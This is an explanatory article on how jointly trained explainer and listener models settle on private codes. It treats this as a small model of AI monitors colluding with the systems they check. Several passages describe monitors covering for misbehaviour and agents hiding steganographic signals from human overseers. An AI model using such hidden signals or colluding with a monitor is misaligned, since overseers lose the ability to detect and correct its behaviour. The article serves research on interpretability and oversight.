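# Collusion between explainers and listeners as a small-scale model of steganographic collusion in AI oversight

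## Explainers, listeners and the worry about colluding monitors

Collusion between an explainer and a listener can occur when two AI models learn a task together. The explainer writes or selects a message about a decision, and the listener tries to recover the decision from the message. The pair can become very good at this without explaining anything, because they can settle on a private code that works between them but that an outside reader takes to mean something else. AI developers now use some AI systems to check others, and this failure resembles, on a small scale, the worry that the checker and the system it checks might coordinate through signals that no human overseer can read.

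### A film review and three models

Suppose a short film review reads, "The first hour drags and the script is thin, but the two leads are wonderful and the ending moved me to tears." The classifier, a neural network whose decisions need explaining, labels it positive. It computes the label through a long series of multiplications, and a person reading those numbers would learn almost nothing about why the leads outweighed the script, or whether they did. So a second model, the explainer, is given the review and the label and picks out a few words, say "wonderful" and "moved". The listener sees only those two words and has to guess the label. It guesses positive, the same label the classifier gave.

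Treviso and Martins (2020) gave the arrangement this form in *The Explanation Game*. They call the listener the layperson, and either the explainer or the layperson can be a human or a machine. They deliberately made their machine listener weak, a linear model that adds up a weight for each word and ignores word order, because they reasoned that a stronger one might do well even with bad explanations. They scored explainers by the communication success rate (CSR), the share of cases in which the listener, given only the message, matches the classifier's output. A match counts even when that output is wrong. If the classifier mistakes a sarcastic negative review for praise, a good message should lead the listener to the same mistake.

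Scoring an explanation by whether a listener recovers the classifier's decision is indirect, but it gives a result that can be counted. Nobody has a list of the classifier's real reasons to compare the explanation with. People can't judge by eye either, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). The idea goes back to forward simulation, which Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed in 2017. In forward simulation, people see the input and the explanation, but not the model, and try to predict the model's output. Treviso and Martins also had a practical reason for using a listener. They thought most existing tests did not address the purpose of an explanation, which is to communicate something to a human user.

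The score cannot measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people, and use a hypothetical system to show how much the two can differ. The system highlights the words on which a classifier supposedly relied, but it actually picks random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights reveal only whether the classifier is right and nothing about how it reasoned. This hardly matters for film reviews, but it matters a good deal when a judge reads an explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

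Treviso and Martins treated successful communication as a criterion of plausibility. When the listener is a machine, even this criterion assumes that the words mean roughly the same to the machine as they would to a person.

### Signals without a dictionary

Treviso and Martins drew on a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in his book *Convention* (1969). The signals in Lewis's game start out with no meaning. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) sets out the basic version. A sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal to a receiver, who sees only the signal and chooses an act. Exactly one act is right for each state. Both players score 1 if the receiver picks it and 0 otherwise, so their interests coincide completely.

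With the film labels, the states in this game are "positive" and "negative", the acts are the two possible guesses, and the signals are a red card and a blue card. Using red for positive and blue for negative works perfectly if the receiver reads the cards that way, and so does the reverse. With three states, three signals and three acts, there are six perfect codes, and nothing in the game favours one over another. The meaning of the signals is, in Skyrms's phrase, "purely conventional". But once a pair is using one of these codes, neither player can switch alone without losing points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes a convention, in Lewis's general sense, as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. Driving on the right is a familiar example.

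A code of this sort can arise without anyone proposing it. Lewis assumed that players choose rationally and have common knowledge of their situation. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* recounts how Skyrms replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple forms of learning. In the smallest game, with two equally likely states, selection leads almost every starting population to a perfect code. With three states, some populations get stuck using one signal for two different states, and when one of two states is much more common, the receiver may end up ignoring the signals. A shared code is therefore not inevitable, but feedback from success can be enough to produce one.

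Unlike coloured cards, words in a film review such as "wonderful" had public meanings before any model used them. *Reasoning in Reference Games* uses the term reference game for a signalling game whose signals have conventional meanings. But these meanings constrain the explainer and listener only if something in their training favours keeping to them, and a reward for recovering the label does not. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017) illustrates this with a teacher network and a student network that learn jointly and so can arrive at any encoding, including one in which the teacher shows a picture of a giraffe to convey "dog".

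The same can be done with the film reviewer's words. An explainer could send nouns when the label is positive and verbs when it is negative, or even just a comma for one label and a period for the other. A listener that has learned the noun rule receives "hour, script, ending" and correctly answers positive. An outsider, meaning a human or machine listener that had no part in the explainer's training, would find those three words meaningless or guess that the review was about pacing. Treviso and Martins anticipated this and warned of "trivial" protocols.

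Theorists of machine teaching, who study how a teacher should choose examples for a learning algorithm, encountered this problem earlier. They called such solutions "coding tricks", and Milli and colleagues describe them as cases where teacher and student "collude" on a protocol fixed in advance. Collusion here means that two models achieve their shared objective in a way that defeats the purpose of the setup, and it doesn't imply that they intend to deceive anyone. In this case, the models met their objective of recovering the classifier's label without explaining to anyone why the classifier chose it, which was the purpose of the setup.

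### AI systems that check other AI systems

"Collusion" has a more serious meaning when applied to people. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the usual definition, in which several actors deviate together from the rules to gain an advantage at others' expense. They may collude explicitly, through secret meetings and written agreements, or tacitly, as when firms only watch and match one another's moves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to AI systems that cooperate where people do not want them to, most obviously in markets.

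Oversight is another such case. People cannot read everything that AI systems now write, so developers use monitors, which are AI systems that check another AI system's outputs or reasoning for its human overseers. Hammond and colleagues observe that a growing number of proposals for safer AI are implicitly multi-agent in this way, although most safety research is still about single systems. A monitor is useful only if it reports what it finds. *Model Organisms of Collusion* (2026) defines the failure as a monitor recognising a misbehaviour and reporting it as acceptable.

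Why would a monitor do that? The worry turns on what it has in common with the system it reads:

- If the two trained together on a reward that rises whenever an output passes the check, training favours any signal that gets outputs passed.
- If they run on the same weights (the numbers that training sets and that fix a model's behaviour), a phrase with some odd significance for one may well have the same significance for the other.
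- If both score better when no alarm goes off, the incentive to raise one is gone, whatever their training history.

*Model Organisms of Collusion* notes that automated auditing pipelines already use models from the same family as both auditor and audited. The fear is that the audited model might put signals in its text that the auditor accepts and a human reader doesn't notice.

### Garbled, coded or deliberate

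Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside text that looks ordinary to an observer. In Gustavus Simmons's classic example from 1984, two prisoners plan an escape in messages that a warden reads, so every message has to look innocent. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, in which the sender embeds information so that nobody can detect its presence. People who discuss AI collusion often use the term for messages that are not hidden, and they often assume a plan where there may be none.

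If the explainer sends "leads ;; hour hour ;;" and the listener answers correctly, a human reader can't tell what the message means, but she knows that she can't, and she can stop trusting it. This is a failure of legibility, not steganography in the classical sense. Garbled text isn't good evidence of a code either, because it can simply be left over from training. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a strangely worded passage of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 model and say it is unclear whether the wording is harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning.

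Ordinary-looking text with a private meaning is more troublesome. Suppose the explainer always writes a full sentence about the acting, but starts it with "The" when the label is positive and "This" when it is negative. The listener can recover the label from the first word alone, while a human reader comes away believing that the acting decided the matter and has no cue to doubt it. This is steganographic in effect, though neither model need aim to hide anything, because the reward was only for recovering the label. The survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reports experiments in which AI agents came to collude by steganography without any explicit incentive, and even under instructions not to. The experimenters concluded that the behaviour need not depend on an "intent to deceive". Optimising the wrong objective can be enough if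 covert communication helps with the task.

Deliberate coordination against an overseer adds intent, in that the systems hide their signals because the overseer would object to them. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, set up coordination that outwardly resembled this in a simulated market. Two sellers received a private instruction about a secret agreement between their companies, under which a message from one of them beginning with S meant that the other should hold its asking price. To everyone else, the message looked like a remark about the market. Because the experimenter wrote the agreement into the instruction, the setup shows how such coordination works, but it doesn't show that models would come up with the aim by themselves.

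A reader who has only the text cannot tell an accidental code from a deliberate one. Idowu and colleagues go further and call it nearly impossible to prove whether a language model intended to coordinate or stumbled into a profitable pattern. The distinction still affects the remedy. If a poorly designed reward produced the code, a better reward may remove it, but a system that aims to get past its overseer has a reason to look for another code.

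### The analogy

The comparison between the two settings comes down to three pairs.

| In explanation experiments | In AI oversight |
|---|---|
| Explainer, which sends a message about a decision | Monitored system, which produces the outputs and reasoning under review |
| Listener, which recovers the decision from the message | Monitor, which judges from that text whether the behaviour is acceptable |
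| Human reader, who wants to know why the classifier decided as it did | Overseer, who wants to know whether the system misbehaved |

The small setting is useful because researchers control all of it. They know the classifier's decision, choose the reward, and can replace the listener with a fresh one to see whether the message still works. The results apply to oversight only to the extent that the analogy holds.

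The second pair is the least secure. An explainer and its listener share a reward by design, but a monitor is supposed to catch misbehavior in the system it reads. Whether the monitor and that system end up sharing a reward depends on how developers train them.

Models can also collude without any signal. In *Model Organisms of Collusion*, the monitor receives no cue from the system it checks; the experimenters trained the monitor to cover for the same misbehaviours that they trained into the system. Denamganaï also distinguishes collusion through shared incentives alone, in which the messages stay neutral and a detector that examines them has nothing to find. An explainer communicates with a listener only through the message, so experiments on private codes can reveal little about a monitor that needs no message to cover for a system.

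## Why training the pair together rewards a private code

Joint training adjusts the explainer and the listener to raise the same average score. For each film review, the explainer sends a message m, and the listener ℓ assigns a probability to each label. The pair's score is log ℓ(y | m), the logarithm of the probability that the listener gave to the classifier's label y. The average reaches its maximum of zero when the listener gives the classifier's label a probability of 1 for every review.

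That formula does not include the English meaning of the message. If the explainer in any trained pair starts sending "dull" wherever it used to send "wonderful", and the reverse, and the listener swaps its readings to match, every probability stays the same, and so does the score. Training therefore does not push a pair that has the words backwards towards using them as English speakers do.

A private code can start by chance. Early in training, the explainer may send "script" slightly more often for positive reviews than for negative ones. The listener's next update raises the probability it gives to "positive" when the explainer sends "script". This makes "script" a slightly better word to send for positive reviews, so the explainer's next update makes it send the word more often for them. After enough rounds, the pair uses "script" to mean "positive".

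### Ten words and two labels

Suppose the explainer may send any one of ten words, whether or not the review contains it. Five express praise (wonderful, moving, funny, gripping, charming) and five express criticism (dull, thin, clumsy, tedious, flat). The listener needs a rule that labels each word "positive" or "negative", so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible rules. Two are useless because they give every word the same label. Under each of the other 1,022, at least one word stands for "positive" and at least one for "negative", so the explainer can always send a suitable word and the communication success rate is 100%.

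Only one of those 1,022 rules agrees with English on all ten words. Another ten get one word wrong and 45 get two wrong, so even someone who tolerated up to two errors would accept only 56 rules, about 5.5%. The rule that gets all ten words wrong works as well as the English one.

How likely the pair is to learn the English rule depends on the models' starting weights, not just on the number of possible rules. If both models start from random weights that treat all words alike, the English rule is no more likely than any of the other 251 rules that split the words five and five. If the listener starts out as a language model, it already associates "wonderful" with praise, which makes the English rule considerably more likely. But the score does nothing to preserve this initial advantage.

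The pair needs only two of the ten words, one for each label, which allows 90 different codes. An English reader could follow 25 of them, but even those don't explain the classifier's decisions. If the explainer sends "wonderful" for every positive review, including one that praised only the soundtrack, the reader recovers every label but never learns why the classifier chose it.

### Words taken from the review

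An obvious fix is to make the explainer choose its words from the review. A listener's rule then works only if every positive review contains a word that the rule assigns to "positive" and every negative review contains a word that it assigns to "negative". Most reviews contain few of the ten words above, so most of the 1,022 rules would fail on at least one review.

The explainer can get round the restriction by using common words. The review about the wonderful leads and the thin script contains "the" four times and "and" twice, and almost any other review of that length contains both words too. So the explainer can select "the" when the label is positive and "and" when it is negative. Each word it shows is in the review, but its choice of word conveys the label. Two labels require only two options, and a review of 22 words offers 22 single words and 231 pairs.

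*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) analyses methods that train a selector (the explainer) jointly with a predictor (the listener) and penalise each part of the input that the selector picks. It proves that if the input fully determines the label and has at least as many parts as there are labels, the best-scoring pair selects at most one part per case. The selector works out the label itself and uses the position of the selected part to tell the predictor which label it is. If the input leaves the label uncertain, the selection can convey the degree of uncertainty, because an input with D parts allows 2^D different selections.

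Developers add the length penalty because they want short explanations, but in this setting it makes a previously neutral objective favour a code over an honest explanation. If a review's label depends on the words "not" and "good", an honest explanation needs both words, while a code needs only one. For one of the two labels, the code needs no words at all, because an empty message can also signal a label.

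Jethani and colleagues also showed this in practice. They ran L2X, a popular method of this kind, on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits and let it select a single pixel per image. Its own predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw the whole image. They then passed the same single pixels to a separate evaluator trained on randomly chosen pixels, which had learned how pixel values relate to digits but could not have learned what the selector's choices meant. Its accuracy was 11.4%, where guessing among ten digits gives about 10%.

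The gap was smaller but still clear on chest X-rays. The task was to recognise an enlarged heart, which about half of the images showed. Accuracy fell from 75.0% with L2X's own predictor to 54.0% with the evaluator. Two radiologists ranked four methods by whether the highlighted regions were enough for a diagnosis, and on average they put L2X last.

### Coding tricks in machine teaching

Theorists of machine teaching had been trying to exclude such solutions since the 1990s. In their setting, a teacher who knows a concept picks correctly labelled examples of it, and a learner has to name the concept from those examples. *On Batch Teaching Without Collusion* (Fallat, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard trick, in which teacher and learner number all the concepts and examples in advance. The teacher then shows the third example to teach the third concept, regardless of their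 content.

Goldman and Mathias (1993), in *Teaching a Smarter Learner*, wanted to let a teacher tailor its examples to a particular learner without colluding with it. Their condition, as Fallat and colleagues state it, is that further true examples must not change the learner's answer. If T(C) is the set of examples the teacher shows for concept C, the learner must answer C for every set of examples that includes T(C) and is consistent with C.

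Suppose the third and fifth concepts are both consistent with the third and fifth examples. If the teacher shows the third example to teach the third concept and somebody adds the fifth, the learner holds the same two examples as if the teacher had shown the fifth to teach the fifth concept and somebody had added the third. The learner can't give both answers, so the trick fails. Fallat and colleagues show that the condition is equivalent to requiring that no two concepts both be consistent with their combined sets of teaching examples.

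The code built on "the" and "and" fails for the same reason. If the explainer adds "and" to the message about a positive review and "the" to the message about a negative one, the listener sees the same two words in both cases. The condition is harsh for film reviews, though. In machine teaching, a true example of a concept never counts against it, whereas a positive review can contain "drags" and "thin". A listener that correctly guessed "positive" from "wonderful" might change its answer after also seeing those two words, even without collusion.

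The condition also allows some prior agreements. Fallat and colleagues give a small example, which can be pictured as a table with four seats, numbered 0 to 3. A concept is any pair of neighbouring seats, so there are four concepts: 0 and 1, 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 0. One teacher always names the first seat of the pair, and another always names the second. Both meet the condition, but "seat 1" means seats 1 and 2 from the first teacher and seats 0 and 1 from the second. A learner has to know which teacher it is dealing with, which Fallat and colleagues think could count as collusion. The agreement also saves effort, because without it the teacher would have to name both seats.

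They therefore propose a stricter condition, under which no other successful teacher may use the same set of messages. This works for some teaching problems, but in the ten-word game it would exclude every code, including the English one, because swapping two words always yields another code that works. When the words have no tie to the review, the pair's success can't distinguish the English code from the others.

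Zilles, Lange and colleagues noted in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (2011) that "coding trick" had no generally accepted definition. Simon and Telle report in *Matching based Parameters* (2026) that many teaching models have kept to Goldman and Mathias's condition, but some recent papers consider it unnatural in certain applications.

Milli and colleagues experimented with the order of training. In one of their tasks, a student network had to infer a hidden rectangle from two points given by a teacher network. When the two trained jointly, the student found the rectangle, but the points had no clear relation to it. The researchers then trained a student on random points from inside rectangles, fixed its weights, and then trained a teacher for it. This teacher gave points close to opposite corners, as human teachers tend to do.

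Another task was to teach concepts such as "red". A sensible teacher shows two red images that have nothing else in common, such as a large square without a border and a small circle with one. Teachers trained for a fixed student chose pairs like this 87% of the time, while jointly trained teachers never did. Random selection produced them 36% of the time. People who saw the fixed-student teacher's examples classified 76% of new images correctly, compared with 71% for people who saw random examples. Milli and colleagues did not test the jointly trained teacher's examples on people.

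To check whether a good start would be enough, they trained the student on random examples first and then trained teacher and student jointly. The result was no easier to interpret than joint training from scratch. This suggests that a language model's knowledge of English may not stop a pair from developing a private code. The evidence is limited, though, because these were small networks on simple tasks, and a large language model has seen far more English than their student had seen random examples.

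### Agreement as a separate part of the loss

The loss is the training score with its sign reversed, so training tries to lower it. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, split this loss into two parts for Lewis's signalling game, with neural networks as speaker and listener. In the version they analysed most closely, the listener has to reconstruct an object X from a message M:

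loss = H(X | M) + average over messages of KL(ρ* ‖ ρ)

The first part, the information term, is the uncertainty about the object that remains once the message is known. It is zero when each message is used for only one object. The second part, the co-adaptation term, compares the actual listener, ρ, with the best possible listener for this speaker, ρ*, which interprets messages based on exactly how often the speaker uses each one for each object. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so this term is zero when the actual listener matches the best one.

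When the label replaces the object, the code built on "the" and "and" leaves no uncertainty about the label after the message, so the first term is zero. The second term is also zero, because a listener that has learned the code matches the best possible listener. A pair that uses plain English also reaches zero on both terms. The co-adaptation term does measure whether the two models read the messages alike, but the correct reading depends on how the speaker uses the words, regardless of their dictionary meanings.

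The listener learns only from the co-adaptation term. The speaker learns from both terms, so it has to make its messages unambiguous and fit them to the way the listener currently reads them.

Rita and colleagues tested how this affects the resulting language. They trained the networks on 4,000 of a million possible objects, each with six attributes that could take ten values. The information term quickly fell to about zero for both training and new objects. The co-adaptation term kept falling for the training objects but grew for new ones. So the messages stayed unambiguous, but the two networks' interpretations matched only for the objects they had trained on. The standard way of training the pair consistently produced this overfitting.

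When the experimenters removed the term in the speaker's loss that made it adapt to its listener, performance on new objects fell by about 15 percentage points. Preventing the listener from overfitting did help. They restarted the listener from scratch after every update of the speaker and ended its training before it began to overfit. To test the resulting messages, they trained a separate listener on them. It scored 0.95 on new objects, compared with 0.58 when speaker and listener had trained continuously together. Similar objects also received more similar messages.

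The speaker's language becomes more idiosyncratic when the listener overfits and more regular when the listener is better trained. But people may be unable to read even a regular language. If the third symbol always gave the object's colour, someone without the key would still not know what it meant. Rita and colleagues were studying how structured languages emerge, and their remedy for overfitting gives no reason to expect words to keep their English meanings.

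### A formal definition of encoding

A method for explaining predictions of whether a patient has bacterial pneumonia or a common cold could highlight the patient's height whenever pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair colour otherwise. Neither feature has anything to do with pneumonia, but anyone who knows the rule can tell the diagnosis from which one is highlighted. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) give this example in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, which sets out to define what is wrong with such explanations.

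Their definition applies to explanations that select parts of an input x with label y. Let v be one possible selection, such as "height", and a the value found there, such as "180 cm". Let E_v be 1 if the explainer selects v and 0 otherwise. An explanation is encoding if, for some set of selections and values that occurs with nonzero probability, y and E_v are dependent given that x_v = a.

Suppose someone already knows that the patient is 180 cm tall, and then learns that the explainer chose to show the height. If this changes the probability of pneumonia, the choice carried information that the height did not. If it doesn't, the explanation is non-encoding, and whatever it reveals about the label comes from the values it shows.

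To apply this to film reviews, we can treat each word in the vocabulary as a part of the input whose value is "present" or "absent". In this example, the explainer works out the classifier's label from the review alone, because Puli and colleagues leave explainers that also see the observed label, and free-text explanations, to later work. Suppose that half of the reviews are positive and all reviews contain "the". Knowing that a review contains "the" leaves the probability of a positive label at 50%, but if knowing that the explainer selected "the" raises it to 100%, the explanation is encoding.

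An explainer can also encode the label using sensible words. For example, a classifier might label nine out of ten reviews containing "wonderful" as positive and the tenth, which is sarcastic, as negative. If the explainer shows "wonderful" whenever it occurs, it is not encoding, and a listener that answers "positive" when it sees the word is right nine times in ten. If the explainer instead shows "and" in the sarcastic reviews, "wonderful" always goes with a positive label, and the listener can be right every time. The extra ten percentage points come entirely from the explainer's choice of when to show "wonderful", and an English reader would find nothing odd about the word.

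Encoding raises the training score. An honest explainer could match the improvement by also showing the words that reveal the sarcasm, but that makes the message longer. If training limits or penalizes length, encoding is the easier way to a perfect score.

Encoding is a broader notion than a private code. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to judge short reviews and select every word it had based its judgement on. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film, then ended with either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the two adjectives. In more than 70% of cases, the model selected the adjective that described the film but left out the closing sentence, which determined which adjective applied. An English reader would guess the label correctly from such an explanation, but would think the adjective alone had determined it. Nobody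 had trained Llama 3 together with a listener for this test, so encoding can occur without joint training, although joint training rewards it.

### Conditions that favour a code

A selection can convey the label only if the explainer has the label or can work it out. Jethani and colleagues' selectors were neural networks that could classify a digit on their own. In experiments with word messages, the explainer receives the classifier's answer. This information is hard to withhold, because a model without access to the classifier's decision can't explain it well.

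A powerful listener makes matters worse, but even a weak one can learn a private code. The deliberately weak linear listener that Treviso and Martins chose can learn all 1,022 rules in the ten-word game by giving each word a positive or negative weight. It can't learn a code based on word order, because "wonderful, moving" and "moving, wonderful" add up to the same total. A stronger listener can tell them apart, which gives the explainer more signals to use, but the pair has little need for extra signals when there are only two labels to convey. The listener's strength matters more when a message has to carry a lot of information.

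The remaining condition is that nobody outside the pair affects the score. If a fixed English reader also had to recover the label, swapping "dull" and "wonderful" would lower the pair's score, because the swap would change the reader's answers but not the listener's. Milli and colleagues' fixed student had a similar effect, since the teacher had to suit its examples to a reader that would not adapt. A person can also play this part. Zilles and colleagues remark that a human teacher and a machine may be unable to agree on a numbering of concepts if the machine represents them differently. Methods for training rationale selectors and prover-verifier training, which adds an adversary, also change what the pair can gain from a private agreement. But an English reader's score would not expose the explainer that sends "wonderful" for every positive review, because that reader recovers every label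 too.

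## An explainer that sees the answer: the experiment with word messages

Treviso and Martins trained an explainer and a listener together and took two precautions against the pair settling on a private code. They then showed the messages to people. On film reviews, people recovered the classifier's decisions almost as often as the machine listener did. On a task about pairs of sentences, the machine listener still did well, but people were unsure of their answer about two-thirds of the time.

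Most of the study concerns explainers that had no listener to adapt to. They pick words by a fixed method, and the researchers then train a listener on each one's messages to see how much it can recover. Written as a formula, the communication success rate is:

CSR = (1/N) × Σ [C(x) = L(E(x, C(x)))]

The sum runs over N test cases. For each text x, C(x) is the classifier's output, the explainer E produces a message from the text and that output, and L is the listener's guess. The square bracket equals 1 if the guess matches the classifier's output and 0 if it doesn't. Because the explainer sees the classifier's output, it can score perfectly by passing that output on in disguise.

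The ready-made explainers have little opportunity to do this. One uses attention, the weights that set how much each word influences the classifier, and sends the words with the largest weights. Another, erasure, blanks out the word with the most attention, runs the classifier again and repeats. A third uses gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a word's input changes slightly. On film reviews from the IMDB dataset, listeners trained on ten-word messages from these explainers reached a CSR of 93.06% for attention, 92.17% for erasure and 86.30% for gradients, compared with 67.30% for ten random words.

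### Two terms and two precautions

For the joint experiment, the explainer became a neural network that learned which words to send. It and the listener trained to reduce a single loss:

loss = −log p(ŷ | m) + ‖h̃ − h‖²

The first term is the listener's cross-entropy, which is the log-probability score described earlier with its sign reversed. Here m is the message and ŷ is the classifier's prediction. In the second term, h is the average of the internal vectors the classifier computes for the words of the text, and h̃ is the explainer's estimate of that average from its own internal vectors. Treviso and Martins call this the faithfulness term because it pushes the explainer to take the classifier's decision process into account.

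However, the message does not appear in the second term, so an explainer could estimate the classifier's internal state perfectly and still send words that had nothing to do with the decision. The term may even make a code easier to learn, because an explainer that can estimate the classifier's internal state already has information about its prediction.

The explainer selects words with a form of attention called sparsemax, which gives many words a weight of exactly zero. Because the weights vary continuously during training, training can adjust them directly to reduce the listener's errors. This makes training easier than a hard yes-or-no choice for each word would, but it also lets the explainer adapt closely to how its listener currently responds to each word.

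The first precaution was a ban on stopwords, a list of 127 very common English words. The ban stops the explainer from signaling "positive" with "the" and "negative" with "and", but the explainer could still use "film" and "movie", ordinary nouns that appear in many reviews.

The second was to hide the classifier's prediction from the explainer most of the time. The probability of seeing it changed linearly during training and ended at a value called β. If β is 0, the explainer sees only the text by the end of training, and if β is 1, it always sees the prediction too. Hiding the prediction makes a code harder to learn but not impossible, because the explainer can often work out the label from the text. Treviso and Martins gave the explainer the same architecture as the classifier, minus the output layer.

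### More access to the answer

To choose β, the researchers trained explainer-listener pairs at four values of β and compared the CSR with the variety of words in the messages. They used two datasets, IMDB and SNLI. IMDB reviews average 280 words and are either positive or negative. Each SNLI example pairs a premise of about 14 words with a hypothesis of about eight, and the classifier decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The explainer picks words only from the premise, while the listener also reads the whole hypothesis.

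They measured variety by entropy. If p(w) is the share of all the selected words that are the word w, the entropy is −Σ p(w) log p(w). An explainer that always sends the same word scores 0, and one that spreads its choices evenly over a large vocabulary scores high. A low value, they reasoned, would reveal a trivial protocol that relied on a few words. These are the results on validation data:

| β | CSR, IMDB (%) | Entropy, IMDB | CSR, SNLI (%) | Entropy, SNLI |
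|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.04 | 6.16 | 80.74 | 9.81 |
| 0.2 | 98.52 | 6.05 | 93.44 | 9.81 |
| 0.5 | 99.68 | 5.63 | 95.81 | 9.45 |
| 1 | 99.92 | 3.72 | 97.49 | 9.01 |

On IMDB, the explainer that always saw the answer achieved an almost perfect score with a very small vocabulary. If its entropy of 3.72 is in bits, as the size of the numbers suggests, that is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 13 words. At β = 0, the equivalent is about 70 words.

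But the vocabulary was already narrow at β = 0. The attention, erasure and gradient explainers scored between 9.38 and 9.62 on the same reviews, so most of the loss of variety can't be due to seeing the answer. Treviso and Martins attribute it to the data instead. Long reviews contain many words, such as "good" and "bad", that recur across reviews and correlate strongly with the label. An explainer that relies on them will have low entropy even if it uses each word in its English sense.

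On SNLI, the measure failed in the opposite direction. Raising β from 0 to 0.2 lifted the CSR by almost 13 points and left the entropy unchanged. Even at β = 1, the messages had higher entropy than the words people highlighted in a separate annotation project (8.72). Entropy depends only on how often each word occurs across all the messages, so a code that used many different words for each label would not lower it. A pair could, for instance, reserve colours and materials for contradictions and animals for entailments.

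The researchers chose β = 0.2 for both datasets as a compromise between a very high CSR and reasonable entropy. CSR rose as entropy fell, which they took as a sign that CSR does not capture the quality of an explanation.

### People in the listener's place

The human test used 200 items drawn at random from each dataset. Two annotators per dataset saw the selected words as a shuffled cloud and predicted the label, with a box to tick if they were unsure. For SNLI, they also saw the full hypothesis. The annotators were told nothing about the explainers, whereas each machine listener had trained on its explainer's messages.

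The CSR is only comparable between explainers of the same classifier. The following four share one:

| Explainer | IMDB, people (%) | IMDB, machine (%) | SNLI, people (%) | SNLI, machine (%) | SNLI, people unsure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 89.25 | 94.00 | 72.50 | 73.50 | 25 |
| Gradient | 73.50 | 84.50 | 65.75 | 72.50 | 32 |
| Attention | 89.25 | 93.00 | 72.00 | 76.50 | 25 |
| Trained with the listener | 96.75 | 98.50 | 58.00 | 93.50 | 65 |

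On the film reviews, joint training produced the best messages for both audiences. The two annotators agreed on 96% of the reviews, more than for any other explainer, although the messages, such as "great excellent" and "bland badly something", averaged only 2.7 words. People matched the classifier's decision more often than the true label, which they matched 89.25% of the time. So the messages led them to the classifier's decision even in many cases where it was wrong.

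People had recovered the classifier's verdict, but the human test did not examine whether words such as "great" and "excellent" were among the reasons for it.

On SNLI, the gap between the machine listener's score and people's was 35.5 points with joint training, compared with 1 point for erasure, 4.5 for attention and 6.75 for gradients. Joint training raised the machine's score by at least 17 points over the other three methods and lowered people's by nearly 8 points or more. If the messages had simply become more informative in ordinary English, people's scores should have risen too.

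Six other explainers worked with other classifiers, so their gaps are only a rough guide. They range from −7.75 points, where people did better than the machine, to 19.75. The largest gap came from an explainer that sends the top words from a classifier with sparsemax attention and had never trained with a listener. A gap of nearly 20 points can therefore arise without mutual adaptation, though none of the six came near 35.5.

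### A private code or a hard task

Treviso and Martins conclude from the SNLI result only that the task requires more sophisticated explainers. They don't call it a private code. Their caution has some merit, because people found these word clouds difficult no matter who or what chose the words. Even with the words that human annotators had highlighted, people were unsure 34% of the time.

A film review in IMDB usually contains words that more or less state the label. In SNLI, labels such as entailment and contradiction describe a relation between two sentences, so no word in a premise like "A man sits at a table in a room" states the label. The explainer can only send words that let the listener work out the relation, which is hard to do from a handful of shuffled words. A pair under pressure to succeed would therefore plausibly use a code on SNLI and get by with ordinary English on IMDB.

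Some of the shortfall on SNLI also comes from the classifier's mistakes rather than from the messages. The classifier is wrong about a fifth of the time, and the machine listener had learned to predict its output, including the errors. People were judging what the sentences meant, and under every machine explainer they matched the true label between 8 and 13 percentage points more often than they matched the classifier.

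Scoring both audiences against the true label removes this disadvantage, and the jointly trained explainer is still the exception. People were right more often than the machine listener with the messages of each of the nine other machine explainers, but with the jointly trained explainer's messages, people were right 70.00% of the time and the machine 78.50%. The researchers had removed the neutral pairs from the test set, so guessing between the two remaining labels would be right about half the time.

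Short messages don't explain the result either. The jointly trained explainer sent 2.8 words on average, compared with four for erasure, gradients and attention, but the human highlights also averaged 2.8 words, and people who saw them were right 83.25% of the time. Chance can't account for the result, because a score on 200 items might easily be off by several points, but not by 35. Having only two annotators is a more serious weakness, since another two might have read the clouds differently.

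The machine listener's training is harder to rule out as a cause of the gap. The listener had trained on messages from a dataset of 549,000 sentence pairs, while the annotators had no training on the messages. But all the other machine listeners had the same advantage, and the one for erasure beat people by only one point. Training therefore produces a large gap only if the messages contain regularities that a listener can learn from practice but not from knowing English.

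The choice of words in the jointly trained messages evidently told the listener something that the full set of words did not. A machine listener that sees only the hypothesis, with no message, matches the classifier in about 74% of SNLI cases, because the wording of the hypothesis often gives the label away. A model of the listener's type that reads the whole premise and the hypothesis gets the true label right 69.81% of the time on the test set. The jointly trained listener reached 77.20% on validation data from a small selection of those words.

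This does not prove that there is a code, because a selector that processes the sentences in order can help a listener that ignores word order by removing distracting words. Attention explainers also beat the full premise by a few points. Treviso and Martins found that CSR generally rises as messages get longer and then falls again, and they note that a message containing the whole text carries no information about how the classifier behaves. But removing distracting words should also help people, and it did not help them in this experiment.

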